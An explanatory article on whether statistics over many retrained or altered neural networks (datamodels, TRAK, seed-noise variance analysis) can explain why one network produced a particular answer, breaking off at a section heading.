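# Can statistics over many trained models explain why a neural network reached a conclusion?

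## What the claim says and which questions it could answer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which a computer tunes by working through examples. The engineers who build one can print out every number in it and still not know why it labelled one photograph "cow" and another "boat". Interpretability research looks for that explanation, often by examining the parts of a single trained network. Another approach, borrowed from the sciences that study populations, is to train or alter many versions of the network, record how the answer changes from version to version, and look for the explanation in the statistics. Whether this can work depends a good deal on what "why" means and on what differs between the versions.

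### Networks and training runs

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant together, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, such as one score for each possible label. Researchers usually count the constants as weights, and together these numbers determine the network's output for any input.

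Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds a small batch of examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that is high when the outputs are wrong), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure, which turns a dataset and some random choices into one trained model. The random choices are mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a single number, the training seed, fixes them.

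Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different weights. To study the consequences, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of Google's language model BERT for two million steps each, varying only the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. They distinguished the artifact (one particular set of trained weights) from the procedure that produced it, and warned that a result from one artifact may not hold for the procedure. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, similarly defines a model instance by its architecture (the layout of units and connections), its starting weights and its training data. Trott does not list the order of the data but allows that one could add further items.

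A network's components are parts larger than a single weight but smaller than the whole network, such as neurons, layers, and attention heads. An attention head is a part of a language model that controls how much each word position draws on the others. The mechanism is the series of internal steps by which one particular model turns an input into its output.

### The claim in its strongest form

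The claim is that researchers should explain a neural network's answer by producing thousands of variants of the model, with different training data, seeds, weights or internal parts, and estimating how far each change moves the answer. Whatever moves the answer most is taken to be the reason for it. On this view, a large network has far too many weights for anyone to read, and a complete record of its arithmetic would explain about as much as a list of every molecule in a storm. But networks are well suited to experiments. Researchers can run one again under identical conditions, retrain it without a thousand of its examples, or disable one of its parts, and they can do so far more often than a biologist could with an animal. Medicine offers an encouraging precedent, since epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer long before anyone had traced the damage through the cell.

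It is hard to find anyone who defends the claim in exactly that form, but several groups defend a large part of it. An early example is *Machine behaviour*, a 2019 review in *Nature* by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues. They described many AI systems as black boxes that even the scientists who make them find hard to interpret, and proposed studying such systems much as ethologists study animals. They wrote that randomized experiments and population-based statistics "must be central to the study of machine behaviour". The studies they had in mind include comparisons of one machine across many conditions and of many machines in the same condition.

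Rahwan and colleagues did not expect these methods to do everything. They adopted a scheme from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, which distinguishes the mechanism that produces a behaviour, the way an individual develops it, its function, and its evolutionary history. They said that the field would need continued work on interpretability methods to study the mechanism. Their populations also differed from the retrained copies of one network considered here, which allow a much cleaner comparison. A typical example of theirs is a set of advertising platforms that all receive the same inputs but may share neither design nor data.

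In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the closest recent argument, which is that a science of AI should study training as a process. They argue that an account of the process would apply to any model it produces, whereas an account of a finished model covers one set of weights. But they see little scientific value in asking why a model did X on input Y. They grant that companies have a use for that question, for example in product assurance and compliance, but call it "fundamentally limited" as science. They prefer to ask why the model developed the behaviour at all. Their argument for studying many runs therefore supports asking a different question, and gives no reason to think that many runs would answer the original one better.

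Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) ran the largest experiment of this kind. In *Datamodels*, they trained millions of networks on random subsets of a dataset and fitted simple formulas that predict a network's output from the subset it was trained on. They too state plainly that their framework concerns whole classes of models and no specific one. The strong claim therefore goes further than theirs.

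### Three questions in one "why"

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cow on a beach as "boat", and someone asks why. They may be asking any of the following.

- (A) Why do models trained this way tend to give this answer?
- (B) What in its training made this model give it?
- (C) By what internal steps did this model get from this input to this answer?

A good answer to A might be that nearly all the beach photographs in the training data show boats, so nine in ten training runs end in the same mistake. That leaves B open, because this network's mistake may come from something peculiar to its own run, such as a few mislabelled pictures that happened to come up near the end. Knowing exactly which training pictures caused the mistake would still not answer C, which concerns what happens inside the finished network when it processes the photograph, such as which units respond to sand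 or to the horizon and how their outputs push the score for "boat" above the score for "cow".

The same distinctions apply to the smoking example. We can know that smoking causes cancer in a population without knowing whether it caused a particular patient's tumour, and we can know both without knowing the chain of events in the cell.

Researchers have made each of these distinctions, though seldom all of them together. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) separate A from B. They point out that earlier methods for tracing outputs to training data predict how a newly trained model would behave on average if the data were different, but cannot predict how a specific model would have behaved. Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often confuses the two questions, and add that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats the details of each seed as noise. That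 is sensible for question A, but those details may contain the answer to question B. On question C, they say most research on the mechanisms of networks is about what computations a model performs, not why those computations developed.

Which of the three counts as the explanation depends partly on what the person asking wants to do. Someone assembling the next training dataset needs the answer to A, an investigator checking whether one batch of pictures made one system faulty needs B, and an engineer trying to repair that system without retraining it needs C. But asking how a network reached a conclusion ordinarily means asking about a route from input to output, which is question C. Answers to A and B may narrow the search for that route, though they do not describe it without further argument.

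The difference becomes exact once each question has a target quantity, meaning the quantity an estimate is meant to measure. Let f(S, s) be the "boat" score that a model trained on data S with seed s gives the cow photograph, and let D be a set of forty suspicious beach photographs.

- For A, a suitable target is the average of f(S, s) − f(S without D, s) over all seeds s.
- For B, it is the same difference at one seed only, the seed of the run that produced this network.
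- For C, training plays no part. One takes the finished network, switches off a component, and subtracts the new "boat" score from the old one.

Even a full set of switch-off effects for C is only evidence about the mechanism, since a researcher still has to work out how the components fit together. Inference between A and B works in only one direction. Ilyas and Engstrom note that accurate estimates for single runs, averaged over seeds, give an accurate estimate for the procedure. A researcher can't recover the single-run effects from the average alone, because many different sets of effects have the same average.

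Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, makes the general point that one has to say what an approximation approximates before asking whether it is accurate. He studies systems that collect their training data as they go, such as a program that repeatedly chooses between two options, sees a reward, and adjusts its later choices. To measure the influence of the first reward, a researcher could cancel the adjustment that followed it, then either replay the later data exactly as recorded or let the altered program choose again and gather new data. The two procedures agree when the dataset is fixed. When the program collects its own data, they can disagree, and Rege gives a case where their results have opposite signs, so the same reward counts as helpful by one measure and harmful by the other.

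### What differs between the versions

The phrase "many variants" in the claim covers several methods, which differ in what the researcher changes. The table lists the main options. It includes the input only for comparison, because changing the input doesn't produce a new version of the model.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with a new seed for every run | The input and the training procedure | A |
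| Training data, with the same seed throughout | The input, the procedure and the random choices of the run | B |
| Training seed | The input, the data and the procedure | A: how far the answer depends on chance |
| Weights, by small random shifts | The architecture, and rough closeness to the trained weights | C in part: which components matter for which inputs |
| Components, switched off or overwritten | The input and the rest of the trained network | C |
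| Input | The whole trained network | C in part: which features matter, with the steps in between unseen |

Nearly identical statistics can answer different questions. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare methods that credit an output to features of the input, to training examples or to components, and find the same few techniques in all three groups. One technique is to leave items out at random many times and fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which items were present. When the items are pieces of an image, the method is called LIME. When they are training examples, the formula is called a datamodel, and when they are components, the method is called COAR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat these fields as one. But because the methods are so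 similar, readers need to know what the researcher left out to tell which question a large coefficient answers.

The row for weights is the most interesting for the strong claim, because it covers research that used statistics over variants to learn about the inside of a single network. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a small language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. They sampled many sets of weights close to the trained ones, varying only one head at a time. If the shifts that made a particular next word less likely also tended to raise the overall loss, they inferred that the head was helping to predict that word, and if those shifts tended to lower the loss, that it was suppressing the word. The pattern over many words let them distinguish the heads of the induction circuit, a known group of components that continues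 a sequence that has already appeared in the text, from the other heads.

So population statistics can be used to study the components inside a model, at least a tiny one whose circuits other researchers had already mapped. It is less clear what the statistics measure. When Baker and colleagues checked their results, they found almost no correlation between a component's score and the change in loss on a word when that component was switched off (ablation). They take this as a sign that their method picks up something new, but it also means that a head's score is a poor guide to what the model would have predicted without that head.

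### Two networks with the same answers

An invented toy example shows why the choice of variants matters so much. Two networks each take two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Network P has one unit and outputs relu(a + b − 1). Network Q has two units and outputs relu(a) − relu(a − b).

| a | b | Output of P | Q's first unit, relu(a) | Q's second unit, relu(a − b) | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
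| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both networks compute "a and b", which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0, but they use different methods. P adds the inputs and checks whether the total exceeds 1. Q starts with a and subtracts it if b is 0.

P and Q both answer 0 on (1, 0), but for different reasons. In Q, the first unit gives 1 and the second cancels it, so switching off the second unit changes the answer from 0 to 1. P's only unit gives 0 on this input, and switching it off changes nothing. An explanation that mentions cancellation is therefore true of Q but not of P.

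Now suppose that a training procedure yields P with some seeds and Q with others, and that a researcher trains ten thousand networks and records their answers on the four inputs. Every network gives the same four answers, so no statistical analysis of those answers can tell which networks contain a cancelling unit. Trained networks can also differ in this way. Biderman and colleagues cite models whose internal mechanisms vary with the seed.

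"The same behaviour" always means the same on the inputs that someone tested, and testing more inputs would have helped the researcher here. On (0.5, 0.5), P outputs 0 and Q outputs 0.5. For inputs from 0 to 1, P and Q agree whenever at least one input is 0 or 1, and differ otherwise.

However, more testing can't always distinguish two networks. Swapping the roles of a and b in Q gives a third network, R, which outputs relu(b) − relu(b − a). For all inputs between 0 and 1, including fractions, Q and R both output the smaller of a and b, so no test in that range can tell them apart. Yet on (1, 0), switching off R's second unit leaves the output at 0, while switching off Q's second unit changes it to 1.

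## Measuring the influence of training data by retraining on many subsets

The most direct way to find out whether a training example affected a network's answer is to retrain the network without it. A single retraining proves little, because two networks trained on identical data can classify the same photograph differently. A researcher therefore needs to compare many networks trained with the example to many trained without it, and usually wants the same comparison for every other example in the dataset. This is question A, with the training data varied between networks, and much of the research on it has tried to reduce the computation these comparisons require.

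### A difference between two averages

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) studied whether image classifiers memorise unusual training examples and whether this makes them more accurate. They defined the influence of a training example on a test image as the probability that a network trained on the full dataset classifies the image correctly, minus the probability that a network trained without that example does. Estimating this directly for each of 50,000 training examples, with a standard error below 0.1, would take millions of training runs.

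They got round the problem by training each network on a random subset of the data. Each example is in some of the subsets and missing from the others, so the same set of networks can be used to compare results with and without any training example. The number of training runs then depends on how much precision the researcher wants, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

Here is an invented case. Someone trains 2,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and tests them all on the photograph of the cow on the beach. Let z be a training picture of a cow standing on sand. Of the 1,000 networks that had z, 850 answer "cow", and of the 1,000 that did not, 600 do. The estimated influence of z is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. Its standard error is

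√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.29. Because a random draw decided which networks had z, the other training pictures are spread evenly over the two groups apart from chance. This makes the comparison a randomised experiment, with z in the place of the drug.

But the researcher will look at 50,000 such estimates. Even if no picture in the dataset had any influence, about 600 estimates would be at least 0.05 above or below zero by chance. An estimate of 0.25 can't plausibly be explained this way, since chance alone would be unlikely to produce even one as large as 0.10, but a long list of small influences would be mostly noise.

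Feldman and Zhang used subsets containing 70% of the data as a compromise, because larger subsets are closer to the full dataset but leave fewer networks trained without a given example. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on the much larger ImageNet. Their error bound implies a typical error of at most about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.049 for ImageNet, and they counted only influences of at least 0.15. To check repeatability, they ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 networks each time. The two runs produced lists of 1,095 and 1,062 pairs of a training image and a test image, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

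They also tested the estimates by retraining on CIFAR-100 without the training images in the high-influence pairs. Accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 percentage points, and nearly all of that drop came from the same test images. So the estimates had identified training images that strongly affected accuracy on particular test images but had little effect on the rest.

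### From averages to a datamodel

A difference of averages measures the effect of one training example at a time. To predict what happens when many examples are missing, Ilyas and colleagues build a datamodel, which takes the whole training subset as its input.

1. Fix one input x, such as a test photograph.
2. Draw a random subset containing a fixed fraction α of the n training examples.
3. Train a network from scratch on that subset and record its margin on x. The margin is the network's raw score (logit) for the correct label minus its highest raw score for any other label, so it is positive exactly when the network is right.
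4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m subsets, S₁ to Sₘ, each with its margin.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from which examples the subset included.
6. Draw fresh subsets, train networks on them, and compare their margins with the predictions.

The formula in step 5 is

g(S′) = w₀ + w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ,

where bⱼ is 1 if the subset S′ includes example j and 0 if it does not. The weight wⱼ (a weight of the formula, and unrelated to the weights inside the network) is the amount that example j adds to the predicted margin. The fitting program chooses the values that minimise

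(1/m) Σᵢ (g(Sᵢ) − marginᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second, known as an L1 penalty, adds an amount for every weight that differs from zero, and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a new photograph, the researcher has to repeat only step 5, since the same pool of networks can be tested on any number of inputs.

Feldman and Zhang recorded only whether the answer was right, but Ilyas and colleagues recorded the margin, partly because it keeps more information. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a network that barely prefers "cow" counts the same as one that overwhelmingly prefers it. For more than 30% of the test images in CIFAR-10 (a similar collection to CIFAR-100, with ten classes), every network was right or every network was wrong, so a regression would have no variation to fit. Least-squares fitting also works best when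 the scatter around the prediction follows a normal distribution. When Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on the same subset and looked at the scatter of four possible outputs, only the margin was close to normal.

The penalty is based on a guess that most training images are irrelevant to any particular test image, so most weights should be exactly zero. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the formula has 50,000 weights, and without some restriction it will fit chance patterns in the subsets used to estimate them. A datamodel fitted without a penalty on 300,000 networks predicted the results of training on new subsets less accurately than one fitted with a well-chosen penalty on 10,000 networks.

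The subset fraction α is harder to choose, because it changes what the weights mean. Suppose the training data contain a near-copy of z. Networks trained on at least one of the two pictures classify the cow correctly 85% of the time, and networks trained on neither do so 60% of the time. Removing z alone from the full dataset changes nothing, because the copy has the same effect. With random halves, networks trained without z still have the copy half the time, so they are right 72.5% of the time on average and the influence of z is 12.5 percentage points. With subsets of 10% it would be 22.5 points, and with subsets of 90% only 2.5.

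All three estimates are correct, but they measure how much z matters when different amounts of data are available, namely a random half, a tenth or nine tenths. A linear formula also has to split the two pictures' joint effect between them. With random halves, it assigns 12.5 points to each picture, so it correctly predicts a 25-point drop when both are removed from the full dataset but wrongly predicts a 12.5-point drop when only z is removed.

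Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where they knew the true effects. Small fractions worked better for detecting the effects of large groups of examples, and large fractions worked better for small groups. They therefore fitted datamodels at several fractions without choosing one as the best.

### How well the formula predicts

For the main CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. Each network took about 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train 40,000 a day and the whole set in about a week. The predictions for new subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the margins of networks trained on those subsets.

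Training a network involves hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before, so there was no obvious reason to expect the outcome to be close to a sum of separate contributions. Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for expecting it and leave the explanation as an open problem.

The figure of 0.99, however, is high partly because of how it was calculated. It compares each prediction with the average margin of 100 networks trained on the same subset, which removes most of the variation due to the training seed. It also pools all the test photographs, and some are easy whatever the subset, which by itself produces a good deal of correlation. The relationship did remain roughly linear for three photographs that the researchers plotted separately. But in an appendix they report rank correlations averaged over individual photographs, apparently using single networks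 instead of averages of 100, and these are much lower. Rank correlation is 1 when predictions and outcomes come in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Estimator | Output recorded | Networks | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Right or wrong | 25,000 | 0.03 |
| Difference of averages | Right or wrong | 100,000 | 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | Margin | 100,000 | 0.21 |
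| Regression with L1 penalty | Margin | 100,000 | 0.32 |

The poor result of the simplest estimator, the difference of averages, is consistent with Feldman and Zhang, who wanted to find a few large influences, a task for which it works. Predicting the output for a whole subset requires adding about 25,000 estimates, most of them tiny and noisy, and the noise swamps the sum. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for random halves and given enough networks, the difference of averages agrees (up to a scale factor) with an ordinary regression on right-or-wrong answers. The improvement down the table therefore comes from using more networks, the margin, and the penalty.

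### What removing the images establishes

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether datamodels' predictions also hold when someone removes images deliberately rather than at random. They looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify a given test image on average. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, they ranked the training images by datamodel weight and removed the top 10, then the top 20, and so on up to 1,280, training 20 new networks on the remaining data each time. They then estimated how many images they would have to remove for the average margin to reach zero, and added 20% to that number as a safety allowance.

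For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images is enough to flip the prediction, according to the paper's summary (the detailed results give 250 or fewer). That is about half a percent of the training set. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best competing way of choosing the images needed more than 600. Mislabelling takes fewer images than removal. When the chosen images were kept but given the wrong label that networks were already most likely to predict, about 35 were enough for half of the test images. This makes sense because removing a picture of a cow only weakens the case for "cow", while labelling it "horse" adds evidence against "cow".

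The researchers checked these estimates by retraining networks without the estimated sets. When they also removed the extra 20%, the mean margin was below zero for 92% of the test images, compared with 67% without the extra removal. A mean margin below zero doesn't quite guarantee that more than half of the networks misclassified the image.

The random subsets already justify a causal reading of a large weight, for the same reason that random assignment does in a drug trial, but only for training sets like the random halves. The removal test trains networks on more than 97% of the data, leaving out a carefully chosen set of images, and a formula fitted on random halves could easily have failed there. Across removed sets of various sizes, chosen in five different ways, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96. Removing even 2,560 images to which the datamodel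 gave zero weight had almost no effect. These results make it unlikely that high-weight images merely resemble the test image and play no part in how networks classify it.

So there can be good evidence for a statement such as "networks trained this way recognise this cow because of these 150 pictures". But the statement is about networks in general, since "Datamodeling studies model classes, not specific models", as Ilyas and colleagues put it. Suppose the average margin falls from 3 to −0.5 when networks are retrained without the 150 pictures. Some of the new networks will still recognise the cow, and we can't tell from the average whether a particular deployed network would have done so if it had been trained without those pictures.

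The result also depends on the training procedure. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the removals with a larger type of network, the same datamodels still predicted the effects, but less accurately.

### Cheaper estimates

A week of computing is tolerable for networks trained on small photographs, but for a language model that takes weeks to train, even a hundred retrainings may be infeasible. One alternative is to estimate the effect of retraining from a handful of trained networks. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) does this in five steps.

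1. They approximate a trained network by a linear function of its weights, which is accurate as long as the weights don't move far. Each example then becomes a list of numbers, its gradient, which records how the output on that example would change if each weight shifted slightly.
2. A gradient has as many entries as the network has weights, often millions, so they compress it by multiplying it with a random matrix. This roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
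3. The network now looks like a logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Statisticians have long had a formula for the approximate effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression, and Park and colleagues apply a simplified version of it.
4. They average the results over several networks, each trained on a different random subset.
5. They set the small scores to zero, for much the same reason that datamodels have a penalty.

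For one network, the scores from the third step are

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q.

Here φ(x) is the compressed gradient for the input x, and Φ is a table of the compressed gradients for all the training examples. Q holds, for each training example, one minus the probability the network gives its correct label. An example therefore scores highly if its gradient points in the same direction as that of x, especially in directions few other examples share, and if the network is still unsure of its label. An example the network classifies with near certainty scores close to zero, because training on it barely changes the weights.

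To compare such methods, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS). One adds up a method's scores for the examples in a random subset and treats the total as a prediction of the output after training on that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs over many subsets. They used 100 random halves of the training data and averaged the outputs of five networks trained on each to reduce the effect of the random seed. On the LDS, TRAK could do as well as datamodels on CIFAR-10 and on a language task, with 100 to 1,000 times less computing. Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an "oracle", accurate but often requiring too much computing to use.

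*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations mathematically and concludes that treating the network as linear adds substantial error, while the leave-one-out formula adds a negligible amount. The scores can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones, though too much compression can prevent even that. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples. Modern image classifiers usually have far more weights than examples, so the proofs show what can go wrong but don't guarantee the same results for the networks discussed here.

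### Small models in place of large ones

Another way to save money is to retrain a small model many times and assume that data affect a large model in the same way. This answers question A only for the small model's training procedure, and applying the answer to the large model requires evidence. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) collected such evidence in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of several sizes on ten different training datasets and measured each model's error on six test sets. If a dataset that helped the small model also helped the large one, their errors should rise and fall together.

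Small models were mostly a good guide to a larger one. This was true of a model with 57 million parameters (adjustable numbers, including the weights) when compared with one of 760 million, although training the smaller model took 175 times less computing. Small models could be informative even on tasks where they did no better than guessing. The smallest model, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less computing, was a good guide on four of the test sets but a weaker one on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions.

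There are two reasons to be cautious about using this result to explain a single answer. First, the ten datasets differed in broad ways, such as whether the text came from Wikipedia or another source, so a small model might rank them correctly without identifying the few hundred documents behind one answer of the large model. Second, when Khaddaj and colleagues looked at individual test questions, agreement between the 57-million-parameter model and the large one depended heavily on the test. Agreement was high for the great majority of questions in HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, but noticeably lower for SQuAD.

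Khaddaj and colleagues came closer to the question of individual examples in their experiments with image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores from small networks and used them to predict the outputs of the largest one on random subsets. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the networks were smaller still. But 0.21 is already low, so the ImageNet predictions were weak even before the networks were made smaller. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low scores to the limits of current estimators and to chance in training, and they warn that better estimators might not carry over between sizes as well.

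For large language models, even checking the estimates is difficult. Computing an LDS requires hundreds of retrainings. Researchers have done this for smaller language models, but Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible for much larger ones. Their paper, *DATE-LM*, therefore tests how useful attribution methods are for three tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic examples, and tracing a stated fact to the documents that support it. No method was best at all three, and simple alternatives that aren't designed to measure influence sometimes did as well or better. The attribution methods became much less accurate at finding toxic examples when the harmless data included safe replies to toxic requests, which look similar to the toxic examples.

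Success at a task like finding toxic text is also weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 removal test. A method may be good at finding such text without being able to predict what the model would have answered if the text had been missing. The case for treating these scores as causes is therefore much stronger for small image classifiers than for the systems whose conclusions people most often want explained.

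### What a perfect datamodel would leave out

Suppose all these practical problems disappeared, and someone had a datamodel for the cow photograph that gave the exact margin, averaged over all seeds, for every possible subset of the training data. That would be enough to answer question A about the data completely. If the datamodel is linear, the effect of the forty suspicious beach photographs is the sum of their forty weights.

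The formula has one term for each training example and a constant. It has no term for a neuron, a layer or an attention head, however accurately it is estimated. It can therefore miss differences in how networks compute, such as the difference between networks P and Q from the earlier example. Suppose two training procedures both learn "a and b" from examples, but one builds networks like P and the other builds networks like Q. If the two procedures, when given the same subset of the examples, always produce networks with the same output on the input (1, 0), their datamodels for that input are identical, although only Q contains a cancelling unit. TRAK uses the internal weights of its networks, but it also produces only a single score for each training example.

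The high-weight images can suggest what a network responds to. Ilyas and colleagues looked for patterns across the datamodels of many CIFAR-10 images and found groups with a similar pose and colour composition. When they removed the training images most important to such a pattern, margins fell for the test images at one end of it and rose for those at the other, with a negligible effect on the test set as a whole. This is good evidence that networks trained in this way rely on something those images share. A researcher could take it as a hypothesis and look for units that respond to the pose or the colours, but the datamodel doesn't show whether such units exist or whether the network reaches its answer through many small cues spread over several layers.

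Hoping to save time, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. With complete retraining, they had found 18,099 memorised training images, meaning that leaving an image out lowered the chance of classifying it correctly by at least a quarter. With only the last layer retrained, they found 38. They concluded that most of the memorisation takes place in the earlier layers. They could not have learned this from the influence estimates from complete retraining, however many networks they trained, because every layer was free to change at once in those runs.

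## Separating the effect of the data from the chance of a training run

A datamodel predicts the average output of many networks trained on the same subset of the data. Any single network's output differs from that average, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the subset.

### Why identical data give different outputs

A network has so many weights that very different settings can fit the same examples about equally well. The random starting weights help determine which of these settings a training run reaches. So does the order of the examples, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Many training procedures add more randomness, for example by flipping or shifting the training pictures at random. They may also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at every step so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them.

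*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a probability distribution over trained networks. The dataset and the training procedure determine that distribution.

### Splitting the variance

Take one fixed input, and let f(S, s) be the output of a network trained on subset S with seed s. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write it as

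f(S, s) = F(S) + ε(S, s).

F(S) is the average output over all seeds for that subset, and ε(S, s) is whatever remains, the seed noise. If both the subset and the seed vary at random, then

Var(f) = Var(F) + Var(ε) + 2 Cov(F, ε).

The last term is zero because, for every subset, F(S) is a constant and the noise averages zero, so their product averages zero. That leaves the variance due to the data (σ_F²) and the variance due to the seed (σ_ε²). The noise-to-signal ratio is r = σ_ε²/σ_F², and the data's share of the variance is 1/(1 + r).

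Suppose there are only two possible subsets, with four runs on each. The runs on subset A give the cow photograph margins of 2, 4, 1 and 5, which average 3. Those on subset B give 3, −1, 2 and 0, which average 1. The two averages have a variance of 1, the runs within each subset have a variance of 2.5, and all eight margins together have a variance of 3.5. So r is 2.5, and the data account for 29% of the variance. A researcher who trained only one network on each subset could get a margin of 1 from A and 3 from B, and wrongly conclude that B was the better training set.

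No method can predict the noise part of a run from the data alone. Let g(S) be any prediction computed from the subset, however complicated. Its average squared error on single runs is

E[(f − g)²] = E[(F − g)²] + σ_ε²,

because the cross term vanishes for the same reason as before. Fitting the formula to more networks, or replacing a linear formula with a curved one, can reduce only the first term. Even a perfect prediction, with g equal to F, leaves an error of σ_ε². Ilyas and colleagues estimated this floor for CIFAR-10 and plotted the error of their datamodels against it.

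The seed determines the noise, so an exact repeat of the run would reproduce it. But a formula whose only input is the list of training examples does not include the seed. Explaining the noise part of one network's answer requires a different kind of experiment, in which the researcher holds that network's random choices fixed.

### How large the noise is

To measure the ratio, Vary and colleagues trained thousands of networks on random halves of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, they trained a small image classifier, ResNet-9, on 300 subsets with 40 seeds per subset, for a total of 12,000 runs. They also trained BERT on QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each language task, they used 400 subsets with 20 seeds per subset.

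The median ratio over the test inputs was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for WikiText-2. At those ratios, the choice of subset accounts for about 23%, 84% and 72% of the variance in a single run's output. So for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, more than three quarters of the variance between networks trained on different halves of the data is not due to which half they had.

The ratios for the language tasks leave out all the chance in the models' earlier training, so they don't show that language models are naturally less subject to chance. The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, whereas BERT and GPT-2 started from weights already trained on large amounts of text. Every GPT-2 run began from the same checkpoint, and the seed controlled only dropout and the order of the data. The GPT-2 figure also leaves out any shift that a seed gave to all the subsets alike. Vary and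 colleagues used the same 20 seeds for every subset and subtracted this shift, so 72% is a share of the variance that remained after the subtraction.

The ratio also depends on how much the subsets differ. If the output were exactly the sum of separate contributions from the training examples, the variance due to the data would be proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of the data in each subset. This product is 0.25 for halves and 0.09 for subsets of 90%. If the noise stayed the same, the CIFAR-10 ratio would rise from 3.43 with halves to about 9.5 with subsets of 90% and about 87 with subsets of 99%. Removing a few dozen ordinary pictures changes the data much less than swapping one random half for another, so its effect is harder to find.

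### How noise lowers the LDS

Noise also distorts the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between a method's predictions for random subsets of the training data and the outputs of models retrained on those subsets. When Park and colleagues introduced the score, they treated the output as a fixed function of the subset to keep the notation simple. Vary and colleagues explicitly target the expected output F.

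The LDS tests predictions that are sums of separate scores, so it can't show whether a method captures how examples interact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two different functions of the subset can produce the same individual scores, and so the same additive predictions.

Nobody can observe F directly. Researchers train R networks on each subset and use their average output, which still contains noise with variance σ_ε²/R. This noise is unrelated to the method's predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the output unchanged but increases the variance of the output. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

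measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + r/R).

The table shows the factor 1/√(1 + r/R) at the three median ratios. This factor is also the highest correlation a perfect method could reach.

| Network and task | r | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

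Rank correlations shrink in nearly the same way. Vary and colleagues found that the two kinds of correlation differed by at most about 0.02 across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs.

A CIFAR-10 score based on five runs per subset, the number Park and colleagues used, is therefore roughly a quarter too low as a measure of how well a method predicts the average network. Laboratories that use different numbers of runs will get different scores for the same method. The formula also helps explain why datamodels had a correlation of 0.99 with heavily averaged outputs but a rank correlation of only 0.32 for individual photographs. If the 0.32 came from single networks with a ratio near 3.43, it would be about 0.67 without the noise.

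### Correcting the score

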